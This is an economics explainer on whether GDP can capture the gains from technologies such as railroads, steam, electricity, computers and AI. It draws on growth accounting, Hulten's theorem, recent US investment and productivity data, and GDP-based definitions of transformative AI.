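GDP growth can slow as technology improves if the technology also makes new goods possible. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, describes an economy with one good, whose output grows by 2 percent a year until a breakthrough automates its production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity in both grows by 30 percent a year, compounded continuously, and people end up buying 66 units of the new good for each unit of the old one. After that, output of the old good doubles every year while the new one stops improving. The old good accounts for 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 100/67, or about 1.5 percent a year. That is slower than before the breakthrough, even though people are much better off.

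In a comment on the post, Jess Riedel points out that the result would be the same if the second good had always been available but people had not wanted it until they had enough of the first. In Riedel's view, this is the ordinary Baumol effect, which depends on people's tastes and not on automation. The past would then be a reasonable guide, because there is no special reason for a great advance in productivity to coincide with a change in what people want.

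Trammell agrees that the mechanism is basically Baumol's, but disagrees that the timing would be a coincidence. People who cite Baumol against fast growth from AI usually have in mind tasks that machines can't do. Trammell's example shows that spending can also shift to slow-growing goods when machines do everything, because the advances that make full automation possible may also create products that nobody could have made before. He would be surprised if this effect outweighed the direct boost from automation, and thinks the new products could even add to growth if they improve quickly.

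### How large is the effect in practice?

Some evidence comes from the long shift of spending between industries. David Baqaee and Ariel Burstein find that when rising incomes cause this shift, it matters roughly twice as much for welfare as standard measures of Baumol's cost disease imply. Part of the reason is that a chained index weights each year's growth by that year's spending shares. If people today care mostly about slow-growing services, the growth of those services should count heavily in earlier decades too, but the index gives them the smaller weight they had at the time.

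This correction lowers estimated welfare growth, while counting the full benefit of new goods raises it. The two errors partly offset each other, but nobody has shown that they are the same size. Trammell and Jones have proposed avoiding both by inferring living standards from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

Defenders of GDP mostly accept that it is flawed and ask what would replace it. Hulten and Nakamura (2022), in *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?*, call it an indispensable tool. The Cato Institute's *GDP Good Actually* describes it as one of the most reliable indicators of human well-being, because it correlates with many non-monetary things people value. This is a strong defence of using GDP to compare countries, or one decade with the next. But it doesn't refute Trammell's argument, which is about futures that nobody can yet observe. Trammell also expects GDP to do well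 in the comparisons its defenders cite.

Going back to fixed early prices would not solve the problem. John Wentworth suggested that GDP at today's prices might at least show how strange the future will look to us. Trammell replies that if someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that runs on it, GDP measured this way might grow enormously, but the world would look much the same.

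### Reading a smooth curve

Real GDP per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate since about 1830, even as railways, electricity and computers arrived. The blog Nintil quotes the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, who finds the curve "very weirdly smooth" and asks whether it means almost nothing affects the economy in the long run.

In Trammell's and Horii's models, GDP can follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart even when progress is very uneven. One good after another can go from impossible to free, and GDP will grow steadily as long as each new good goes through a similar cycle of prices and quantities. Wentworth reached a similar conclusion using GDP at recent prices, but these models use a chained index, so chaining does not remove the problem.

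Two centuries of steady GDP growth are still evidence that technological change as a whole did not suddenly speed up. If everything in the exploding-goods model happened twice as fast, in the same order, GDP growth would double from 400 to 800 percent per period. Steady growth is much weaker evidence about the direction of technological change, such as whether inventors were creating more new goods than before or improving old ones.

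Like the choice of prices, these problems mostly affect the last two centuries of the long GDP series. Trammell points out that economies in the Malthusian past mostly produced more of a single good, the bundle of food, clothing and shelter that keeps a person alive. With only one good, spending can't shift between goods, so the order of inventions hardly affects measured growth. Once birth rates fell, growth came mainly from new kinds of goods, and measured growth began to depend on how much people were spending on each good when it improved.

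If Trammell's guess is right, the way the index treats new goods also helps explain why GDP has grown more slowly since 1990 than it would have on Roodman's accelerating curve. In that case, technological progress may have slowed less than the GDP figures suggest.

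## How much growth can be credited to one technology?

Comparing output before and after an invention shows how much the economy grew, but much of that growth might have happened anyway. The part due to the invention is the difference between what people produced and what they would have produced at the same date without it, using the next best method.

American railroads are the classic case. Boats carried about six times as much freight as railroads in 1851–52, but by 1889 railroads carried about five times as much as boats. Many historians concluded that the country could hardly have grown without railroads. Fogel (1962) objected in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* that shippers will abandon canals even if trains are only slightly cheaper, so the shift to rail shows that trains cost less but not how much less.

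### Fogel's railroads

Fogel measured the difference with what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railroads:

Social saving = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *Q*₁

Here *P*₀ is the price of the old method, *P*₁ is the price of the new one, and *Q*₁ is the quantity people bought once they had the new one. He began with the wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from the big Midwestern markets to the East and South in 1890.

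| Item | Extra cost without railroads ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving goods from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Larger stocks, because boats were slow and stopped for five months a year | 48 |
| Wagons to towns away from the water | 20 |
| Canals and river works that taxpayers had funded | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

Water was cheaper than rail on freight charges only. When the other costs are included, railroads saved $70 million, or 0.6 percent of the $12 billion national product. Fogel rounded this up to about 1 percent and calculated that losing that much would have set the economy back by about three months.

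In a book two years later he extended the estimate to all freight. *Social savings* (Leunig 2010), a review of the method, gives Fogel's upper limit for 1890 as 4.7 percent of national product, excluding passengers. The estimate depends heavily on what would have replaced rail. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. Fogel argued that people would have used waterways instead, and would have dug 37 more canals totaling 5,000 miles. He planned their routes from detailed maps of the terrain.

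### Why the social saving can be too high or too low

The formula assumes that people would have bought just as much transport at the old price, but they would have shipped and travelled less, so it overstates their gain. Leunig calculates the overstatement for a good on which people spend the same total amount whatever its price. The true gain is 95 percent of the social saving if the price falls by 10 percent, 69 percent if it halves, and 26 percent if it falls to a tenth.

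The method gives implausible results when a price falls very far. In the earlier example of an economy that makes only bread and light, the price of light falls from $10 to 2 cents and people then buy 1,000 units. The social saving is $9,980, about 50 times what the whole economy spends in a year. The formula also needs an old price, which a new good often doesn't have.

Fogel could accept an overestimate, because he wanted to show that even a generous figure was small. The more serious objection is that his figure might be too low. The economist Paul David argued that cheap transport lets other industries grow and become more efficient, which could make the benefit ten times as large, but he gave no examples. Leunig suggests the mail-order firm Sears, which had a 786-page catalogue in 1897 and could hardly have supplied its customers by canal boat.

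*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) estimates an effect of this kind from county-level census data on manufacturing. On average, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. This suggests that something, such as a lack of credit, kept factories smaller than they should have been. When a railroad gave them access to more customers, they expanded, and the extra output was worth more than it cost to make, a gain that freight costs do not reflect.

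Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower without railroads. They add this to Fogel's estimate of a 2.7 percent direct loss, for a total about three times his. More canals would have recovered only a small part of the loss. If some of the gap between revenue and cost reflects expenses missing from the census, the true effect is smaller.

In a version of the estimate where fewer people move to the United States, the loss rises to 27 percent. That may be the right figure for American output, but it is too high for world GDP, because the people who didn't move would have produced something in their own countries.

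### Steam in the growth accounts

Growth accounting divides growth among its immediate sources. The usual starting point is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *α* is capital's share of income, often about a third. *A* is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers whatever makes the same capital and labour produce more. It follows that

growth of *Y*/*L* = *α* × growth of *K*/*L* + growth of *A*

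If capital per worker grows by 3 percent a year and output per worker by 2 percent, then with capital's share of income, *α*, at one third, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and total factor productivity (TFP) for the other. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) points out that nobody observes TFP directly, so any error in measured output carries over into it. The downward revision of British growth estimates for the early nineteenth century lowered estimates of TFP growth by a similar amount.

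Economists isolate one technology by giving it its own terms in the equation. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) does this for Britain. Steam's contribution is the growth of steam power per worker multiplied by the share of national income earned from engines, plus a similar term for improvements in the engines. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year, but the income share was only 0.1 percent, so the first term comes to 0.004 percentage points a year. Between 1850 and 1870, the growth rate was 5.2 percent and the share was 1.2 percent, so the term rises to 0.06 points.

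| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. The early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, and engineers did not understand the theory behind them until around 1850.

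Steam's contributions in the table compound to a rise of about 23 percent in output per worker over the 150 years. Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker rose about 2.8-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, steam therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth, nearly all of it after 1830.

Crafts warns that growth accounting does not show how much slower growth would have been without steam. Some of the money spent on engines would have gone into waterwheels or canals instead, so in this respect the method overstates steam's effect. But it leaves out benefits to other industries that engine makers were not paid for. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. They may have been considerable later, when better engines helped factories to cluster in towns. Growth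 accounting is least reliable for technologies that change how much people invest elsewhere or how fast other industries improve. It also misses any new goods that the output figures leave out.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate for AI

Suppose trucking costs 5 percent of GDP and an invention makes it 10 percent cheaper. The country can have the same trucking as before and has resources worth 0.5 percent of GDP to spare. Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, generalises this:

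growth of GDP ≈ share of the economy × cost saving

An industry's share is its total sales, including sales to other firms, divided by GDP. The theorem holds for small changes in an economy with efficient markets, where moving a few workers or machines from one use to another barely changes total output. Fogel's method is similar, because a social saving divided by GDP is also a cost saving multiplied by a share.

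The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first released as a working paper in 2024. He estimated that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks in the American economy within ten years (Fortune, 2024) and cut their cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a rise in TFP of 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.06 percent a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula.

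| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | about 0.7% | 6.8% |

The gap is tenfold, although no single input differs by much more than a factor of three. Aghion and Bunel's best point is that the 23 percent in the second row comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI will not get any cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as they had been, the share rises to about half.

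Later estimates are mostly higher than Acemoglu's. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) starts from his method and gets 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic used time savings in conversations with its model Claude to estimate that existing models could add 1.8 points a year to growth in American labour productivity. According to The Decoder, it halved this figure two months later after counting the tasks at which Claude failed. Labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, so Anthropic's figures are not quite comparable with Acemoglu's.

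The formula should use the net saving. Frey (2026) argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that someone has to check what AI produces, and that the time this takes can cancel much of the time saved. How much depends on the systems' reliability, which changes from one model to the next. Acemoglu took his figures for savings from experiments published in 2023, so his estimate is now mainly useful as an example of the method.

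### Large changes, new goods and faster invention

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows what can go wrong when the change is large. It uses the same 19.9 percent of tasks and 57 percent labour share, but assumes that AI raises productivity in those tasks by 175 percent. Multiplying the three figures gives a 20 percent gain over ten years.

A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive produces 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts the cost of each unit by 64 percent. For small changes the two percentages are nearly the same, so either can go into the formula. For a change this large, the result depends on how much more of the output people want. The economy grows by about 8 percent if people need the tasks in fixed proportion to everything else, and by 12 percent if they keep spending the same share of their money on them. The 20 percent figure comes from valuing all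 the extra output at the old prices, which also makes the social saving too high.

Acemoglu's calculation covers cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. A good that does not exist yet has no share of the economy, so its estimated gain is zero. If AI leads to a medicine that nobody could have made before, that benefit needs a separate estimate.

The contribution of technologies that speed up invention is even harder to estimate. Aghion and Bunel give the example of better glass polishing, which made it possible to see microbes. Lens grinding was a tiny part of the seventeenth-century economy, so multiplying the cost saving by lens grinding's share would have given a gain close to zero, however much better lenses later contributed to medicine. Aghion and Bunel leave this effect out of their estimate of a 6.8 percent gain. A permanent increase in growth of only 0.1 percentage points a year would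 match that one-time gain after about 66 years and exceed it from then on.

Whether AI will have such an effect is an open question. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by the economist Charles Jones, who expects that the research steps that are hard to improve will hold back the rest. It also describes a model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite these bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. Hulten's theorem gives no basis for choosing between them, because it takes the rate of invention as given.

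### Why the gains come late

Electricity gave American growth its largest boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Early electric factories replaced the steam engine with one large motor, but a central shaft still drove all the machines, as in water-powered mills, so managers had to line up similar machines beside it. From the 1910s, factories could give each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-story factories.

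The delay with computers was shorter than people thought. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts and Woltjer collect estimates that give context for his remark.

| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to growth in labour productivity (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
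| | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with benefits to other industries |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

When Solow made his remark, computers were already contributing more to growth than steam or electricity ever had. Part of the difference arises because American price indexes adjust for the quality of computers. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds up to about 0.2 percentage points, but the contribution of computers is larger even without it.

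Part of the delay may only reflect how productivity is measured. Suppose a factory has 100 workers and makes 100 units a year. For one year, ten of them redesign the work instead of making units, and output falls to 90. The redesign is an investment, but it is usually recorded as a running cost, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The next year all 100 workers make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the true improvement over the old factory is 20 percent.

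The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and BNP Paribas applies the idea to AI. It is plausible, since firms do spend heavily on training and reorganisation. But weak growth now would always be compatible with hidden investment, so people could use the idea to explain away any disappointing figure. To test it, economists need separate estimates of that investment. The economist Jonathan Haskel takes this approach in a talk that MS2Discovery announced in 2026. His central estimate, which includes investment in data and other intangibles, is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

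Unmeasured investment is only one cause of delay. Steam was slow to raise productivity mostly because early engines were expensive to run, so the delay would have appeared even in better economic accounts.

### Crediting a revolution to one machine

The opposite mistake is to credit all the growth of a period to its most famous invention. Aghion and Bunel come close to this in a second estimate, which assumes that AI will raise growth as much as earlier technologies did. European productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the 1920s, and they attribute the whole 1.3-point increase to electricity. In the American growth accounts, electricity's contribution rose by less than 0.3 points between the same periods, even when benefits to other industries are counted. For computers, their method gives 0.8 points, close to the 0.7 in the growth accounts.

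Crafts calls it "surely misconceived" to base an account of nineteenth-century British growth mainly on steam. Even cotton, the most dynamic industry, produced only about a quarter of Britain's total factor productivity (TFP) growth between 1780 and 1860. Yet in a separate paper, Crafts (2002) found that technological change as a whole explains all of the acceleration in output per worker during the Industrial Revolution. The growth came from many inventions, most of them much less famous than Watt's engine.

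Adding up the effects of individual technologies also doesn't give their combined effect. If two inventions are useless without each other and together raise output by 10 percent, removing either one loses the full 10 percent, so their separate effects add up to 20 percent. Farming is an extreme case, because without it the world could feed only a small fraction of its people. Nearly all of today's output therefore depends on farming, but nearly all of it also depends on metal tools.

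*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) similarly distinguishes general purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and computers, which improve for a long time and spread to many uses, from the Industrial Revolution, a broader change that none of them matches alone. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution means comparing one technology with the combined effect of many. Steam is a closer comparison for AI alone, and the Industrial Revolution is a fair one only if we also count the later inventions that AI makes possible.

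## What do GDP figures show about AI so far?

World GDP grew by 3.4 percent in 2025, the same as its average since 2000, so AI has not yet visibly changed world growth. The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Neither rate is unusual compared with the average of 3.1 percent since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026).

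The US national accounts show a very large boom in AI investment but much less of what people and firms gain from using AI. Economists disagree about why.

### Investment and imports

Four economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) and did most of the work by June 2026. A Chinese news report on the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), gives its main numbers. Companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new data centers in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. In the paper's middle scenario, investment related to data centers reaches more than $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, or over 2 percent of GDP. Shortages could slow this investment, since some gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive, up from two.

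Much of this spending adds nothing to American GDP. Statisticians add up GDP by type of buyer:

GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*

Here *C* is household consumption, *I* is investment, *G* is government spending, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. The formula subtracts imports because *C*, *I* and *G* already include them, so buying a foreign chip neither raises nor lowers GDP.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that a typical 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds for computing equipment and one-third for buildings and power. The economist Jason Furman assumes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that imports supply close to 90 percent of computers but only about 10 percent of construction. Combining these figures gives the following entries in the accounts.

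| Entry | Effect on GDP ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Investment | +8.2 |
| Imported computing equipment | −4.9 |
| Imports for buildings and power | −0.3 |
| GDP | +3.0 |

Imports offset 63 percent of the investment in this example. For the boom as a whole, Carollo and colleagues estimate the share at about half, and Furman estimates it at 75 percent.

The quarterly data show the same thing. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Final sales to private domestic purchasers, which cover household spending and private investment without subtracting imports, grew 5.8 percent, according to Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026). GDP grew 1.5 percentage points more slowly, although government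 spending, exports and inventory changes also affect that gap.

World GDP includes more of the AI boom than US GDP does, because one country's imports are another's exports. When a Taiwanese factory makes a chip for an American data center, the value it adds counts in Taiwan's GDP.

### GDP without the boom

In 2025 Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. The calculation does not subtract imported equipment, and it doesn't mean that the economy would have stopped growing without AI. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), Furman reasoned that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the lost growth.

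By November 2026 he had a more careful estimate, made with FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting. He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, actual spending exceeded that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of this went to imported equipment.

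| Change by the third quarter of 2026 | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers alone | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centers and the stock market boom | +0.6% | −0.3 points |

The stock market matters because households spend more when their shares rise in value. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

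The 0.3 percent is the total effect on GDP since the spending began to rise sharply in mid-2024, or little more than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. In the model, if the construction boom ended and share prices lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

Higher interest rates also limit the effect. The economy was already near full employment, so in the model the central bank raises rates in response to the extra demand, which discourages other investment such as housing. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen, from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Adjusted for construction costs, spending on new factories fell 22 percent in a year, though AI is unlikely to be the only reason.

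Competition for chips has also raised prices. According to 金融界, prices for a group of consumer goods including computers and video and audio equipment rose by almost 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 percent a year over the previous three years. More expensive software contributed to the rise, and some software firms may be passing on the cost of new AI features. Carollo and colleagues find that the effects have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

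Furman's estimate covers only the effects of increased spending. It leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, including whatever the new data centers produce. He thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### Nvidia's missing income

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that much of the price of imported AI servers pays for American work that GDP never records. Nvidia designs chips in the United States and pays foreign contractors, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. It then sells the chips to foreign server makers, which sell the finished servers to American data centers.

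In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000. An American company then buys the chip inside a server for $50,000. Nvidia adds $30,000 of value, and foreign firms add $20,000.

| Entry | What the accounts should show | What they do show |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

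The $30,000 export is missing because American customs records cover goods that cross the US border, and Nvidia sells these chips while they are still abroad. The sale isn't recorded as an export of intellectual property either, because TSMC never pays Nvidia for the designs. A separate category covers goods that American firms buy and resell abroad, but only if nobody changes the goods in between. Nvidia's chips don't qualify because contractors package them before the sale.

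GDP includes the cost of designing the chips, as investment in research. It also includes most of what Apple earns on iPhones in the United States, because Apple adds its markup after the phones enter the country.

Epoch AI asked BEA to confirm its analysis. BEA answered that neither customs documents nor other sources contain the information it would need to record such sales.

To estimate the missing value, Epoch AI used the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States. It found that official figures have understated American growth over the past year by about 0.3 percentage points. If Nvidia's share of the economy stopped rising, GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be about right. Epoch AI calculates that the understatement of growth could approach 2 points a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially.

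Nvidia's markup is also missing from world GDP. Taiwan follows international guidelines and leaves it out of its exports, so no country counts it. But the effect on the world total is small, because Nvidia made around $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026, about 0.1 percent of world GDP.

Gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up what people and firms earn from production, can help check for missing output. In theory it equals GDP, and it does include Nvidia's profits. But GDI has its own errors, such as income that people hide from the tax authorities, and in early 2026 it was 0.9 percent lower than GDP. In August, BEA (2026) estimated that GDP had grown by 1.5 percent in the second quarter and GDI by 2.2 percent. Missing exports would produce such a gap, but BEA later revised GDP growth to 2.2 percent as well, so a difference in a single quarter is weak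 evidence of missing output.

Under international guidelines issued in 2025, statisticians should count sales like Nvidia's as exports. BEA took five years to adopt the previous update to the guidelines. Counting these sales as exports would show that Americans produce more AI equipment than GDP now indicates, but it wouldn't show whether the equipment makes its users more productive.

### Adoption, jobs and productivity

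Many people have used AI, but far fewer use it intensively. The following figures are from 金融界's account of the Federal Reserve paper.

| Group | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Adults, outside work (2025) | about 50% |
| Workers, at work (early 2026) | over 40% |
| Workers, at work every day | about 10% |
| Firms, in the Census Bureau's survey | about 20% |
| Firms, in other studies | 58% to 78% |

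Estimates of AI adoption by firms differ because surveys vary in how they word their questions, which firms they cover and how they weight them. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a Census figure of about 18 percent for the end of 2025. Firms often limit AI to a few areas, such as IT, marketing and finance, and use it less in research and development, where it might do most for long-run growth.

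If the tenth of workers who use AI every day each produced 10 percent more and nobody else produced more, output per hour would rise by only about 1 percent. That increase would be hard to see in national figures if it were spread over two or three years.

AI may have already affected some jobs. One study that Carollo and colleagues cite finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, mostly because of less hiring rather than layoffs. These occupations account for a limited share of total employment, so any effect on the national unemployment rate is hard to detect.

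US productivity growth has been strong recently. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released on December 8. The estimate a month earlier was 3.6 percent, as Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. Quarterly figures vary so much that longer periods are a better guide.

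| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Recent growth is faster than in the 2010s but close to the post-war average. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly predates generative AI and probably has other causes.

Output per hour can also rise because firms run their workers and machines harder during a boom. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes this effect. It grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 2.5 percent for labor productivity. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, concludes that almost none of the productivity boom remains after the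 adjustment.

But TFP growth also excludes the effect of extra equipment, so new capital, including the data centers, probably accounts for some of the difference between the two numbers. Still, the low TFP figure is evidence that using AI has not yet produced a large gain.

### Gains that GDP leaves out

Much of the AI that firms buy is an input rather than a final product. Suppose a law firm buys $10,000 of AI services. The AI company's sales rise by $10,000, but the law firm's value added falls by the same amount because it has bought more inputs. GDP rises only if the law firm then produces more, or if it needs fewer people and the others produce something elsewhere. If the lawyers just finish the same work earlier, GDP stays the same. If they write better contracts for the same fee, GDP rises only if the price index adjusts for the better quality.

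GDP misses most of the value of free AI tools, as it does with Facebook. They can even reduce GDP. If someone uses a free chatbot instead of paying a translator $200, GDP falls by $200 unless they spend the money on something else.

Research can also be worth far more than GDP records. As an example of AI speeding up research, Carollo and colleagues mention the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. GDP includes the cost of such research as investment, but it can miss much of the proof's value because anyone can build on it for free.

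*What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates that AI is worth an average of $124.50 a month to its users, with a median of $11.40. If about half of America's roughly 270 million adults use AI and these values apply to them, its total value to users is roughly $200 billion a year using the mean (about 0.6 percent of GDP), or $18 billion using the median (about 0.06 percent).

Even the higher figure would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth since ChatGPT appeared. That is more than economists usually estimate for Facebook, but too little to amount to an economic revolution. The calculation leaves out gains to firms and to people who benefit from AI without using it.

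### Small, delayed or mismeasured?

Carl Benedikt Frey thinks the gains really are small, mainly because people have to check what AI produces. He cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support workers 14 percent more productive on average, and a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. He thinks the results differ because a customer-support answer is easier to check than a change to a complex program. But the programmers used tools from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current systems.

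People have underestimated new technologies before. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that in 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. By then, the United States was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology.

Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan think the gains from AI may still come. Their 2026 paper, *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, models AI adoption as a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls before it rises.

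Lending to firms supplying the AI boom has grown about 6 percent more than lending to other borrowers at the same banks, even though interest rates on those loans rose more. This is evidence that the construction boom can continue despite higher rates. It is much weaker evidence of hidden investment by the firms that use AI, because the loans went to industries that supply the data centers.

In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas wrote that newly revised national data were showing signs of gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues disagree about the cause of the recent pickup. They think AI's effect on productivity is small now, but they also expect it to be large and lasting eventually.

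Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks AI could bring the biggest economic transformation in history and barely show up in the data, as Khanna (2026) reports in *Now you see it, now you don't*. The Nvidia gap and the value of free tools partly support his view, but on current estimates neither is large enough to hide a transformation on that scale.

These explanations could all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about firms that adopted AI early.

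| Evidence | If the effect is small | If it is delayed | If it is mismeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured productivity of early adopters | Stays close to that of similar firms | Falls behind, then moves ahead | Stays close to that of similar firms |
| Their spending on training and reorganisation | Need not be high | High before the gains appear | Need not be high |
| Counts and quality of what they produce, such as cases resolved | Little change | Improve later | Already improving faster than measured output |
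| Payment that users would want to give up AI | Stays low | Rises as people find more uses | Already high |

Data on individual firms are more useful than national totals for judging AI's effect, because national totals also reflect everything else that affects the economy. If daily use becomes common, firms finish reorganising, and the heaviest users still have no lead in measured productivity after several years, delay would be a poor explanation. Economists would then have to count what those firms produce and check its quality directly to tell whether the effect was small or mismeasured.

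American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) report that AI has made their firms more productive, but the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive. The executives may be too optimistic, but the measurements may also be too low. The gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting, and price indexes often miss improvements in what firms sell.

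## Is faster GDP growth a good test of how large a change AI brings?

Some of the best-known definitions of a large AI transition are thresholds for future GDP growth. In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes transformative AI as AI with an impact on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Her measurable test is whether it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that an economy that used to double every 25 years would double about every two and a half years.

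Cotra's employer, a philanthropic funder, wanted to know how soon such AI might arrive so that it could choose which causes to support. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives her threshold as world growth of about 20 to 30 percent a year. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes a version in which growth would speed up tenfold if people used the AI wherever it was profitable. By this version, AI could meet the threshold even if regulators kept it off the market, but nobody could then confirm that from GDP figures.

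Paul Christiano uses GDP to define how gradual the transition is. He calls it a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year. If growth is 12, 20, 35 and 60 percent in successive years and then reaches 100 percent, output grows 2.9-fold in the four years before the year in which it doubles, so the takeoff is slow. If growth instead jumps from a steady 3 percent to 100 percent, output grows by only 13 percent in the previous four years, and the takeoff is fast.

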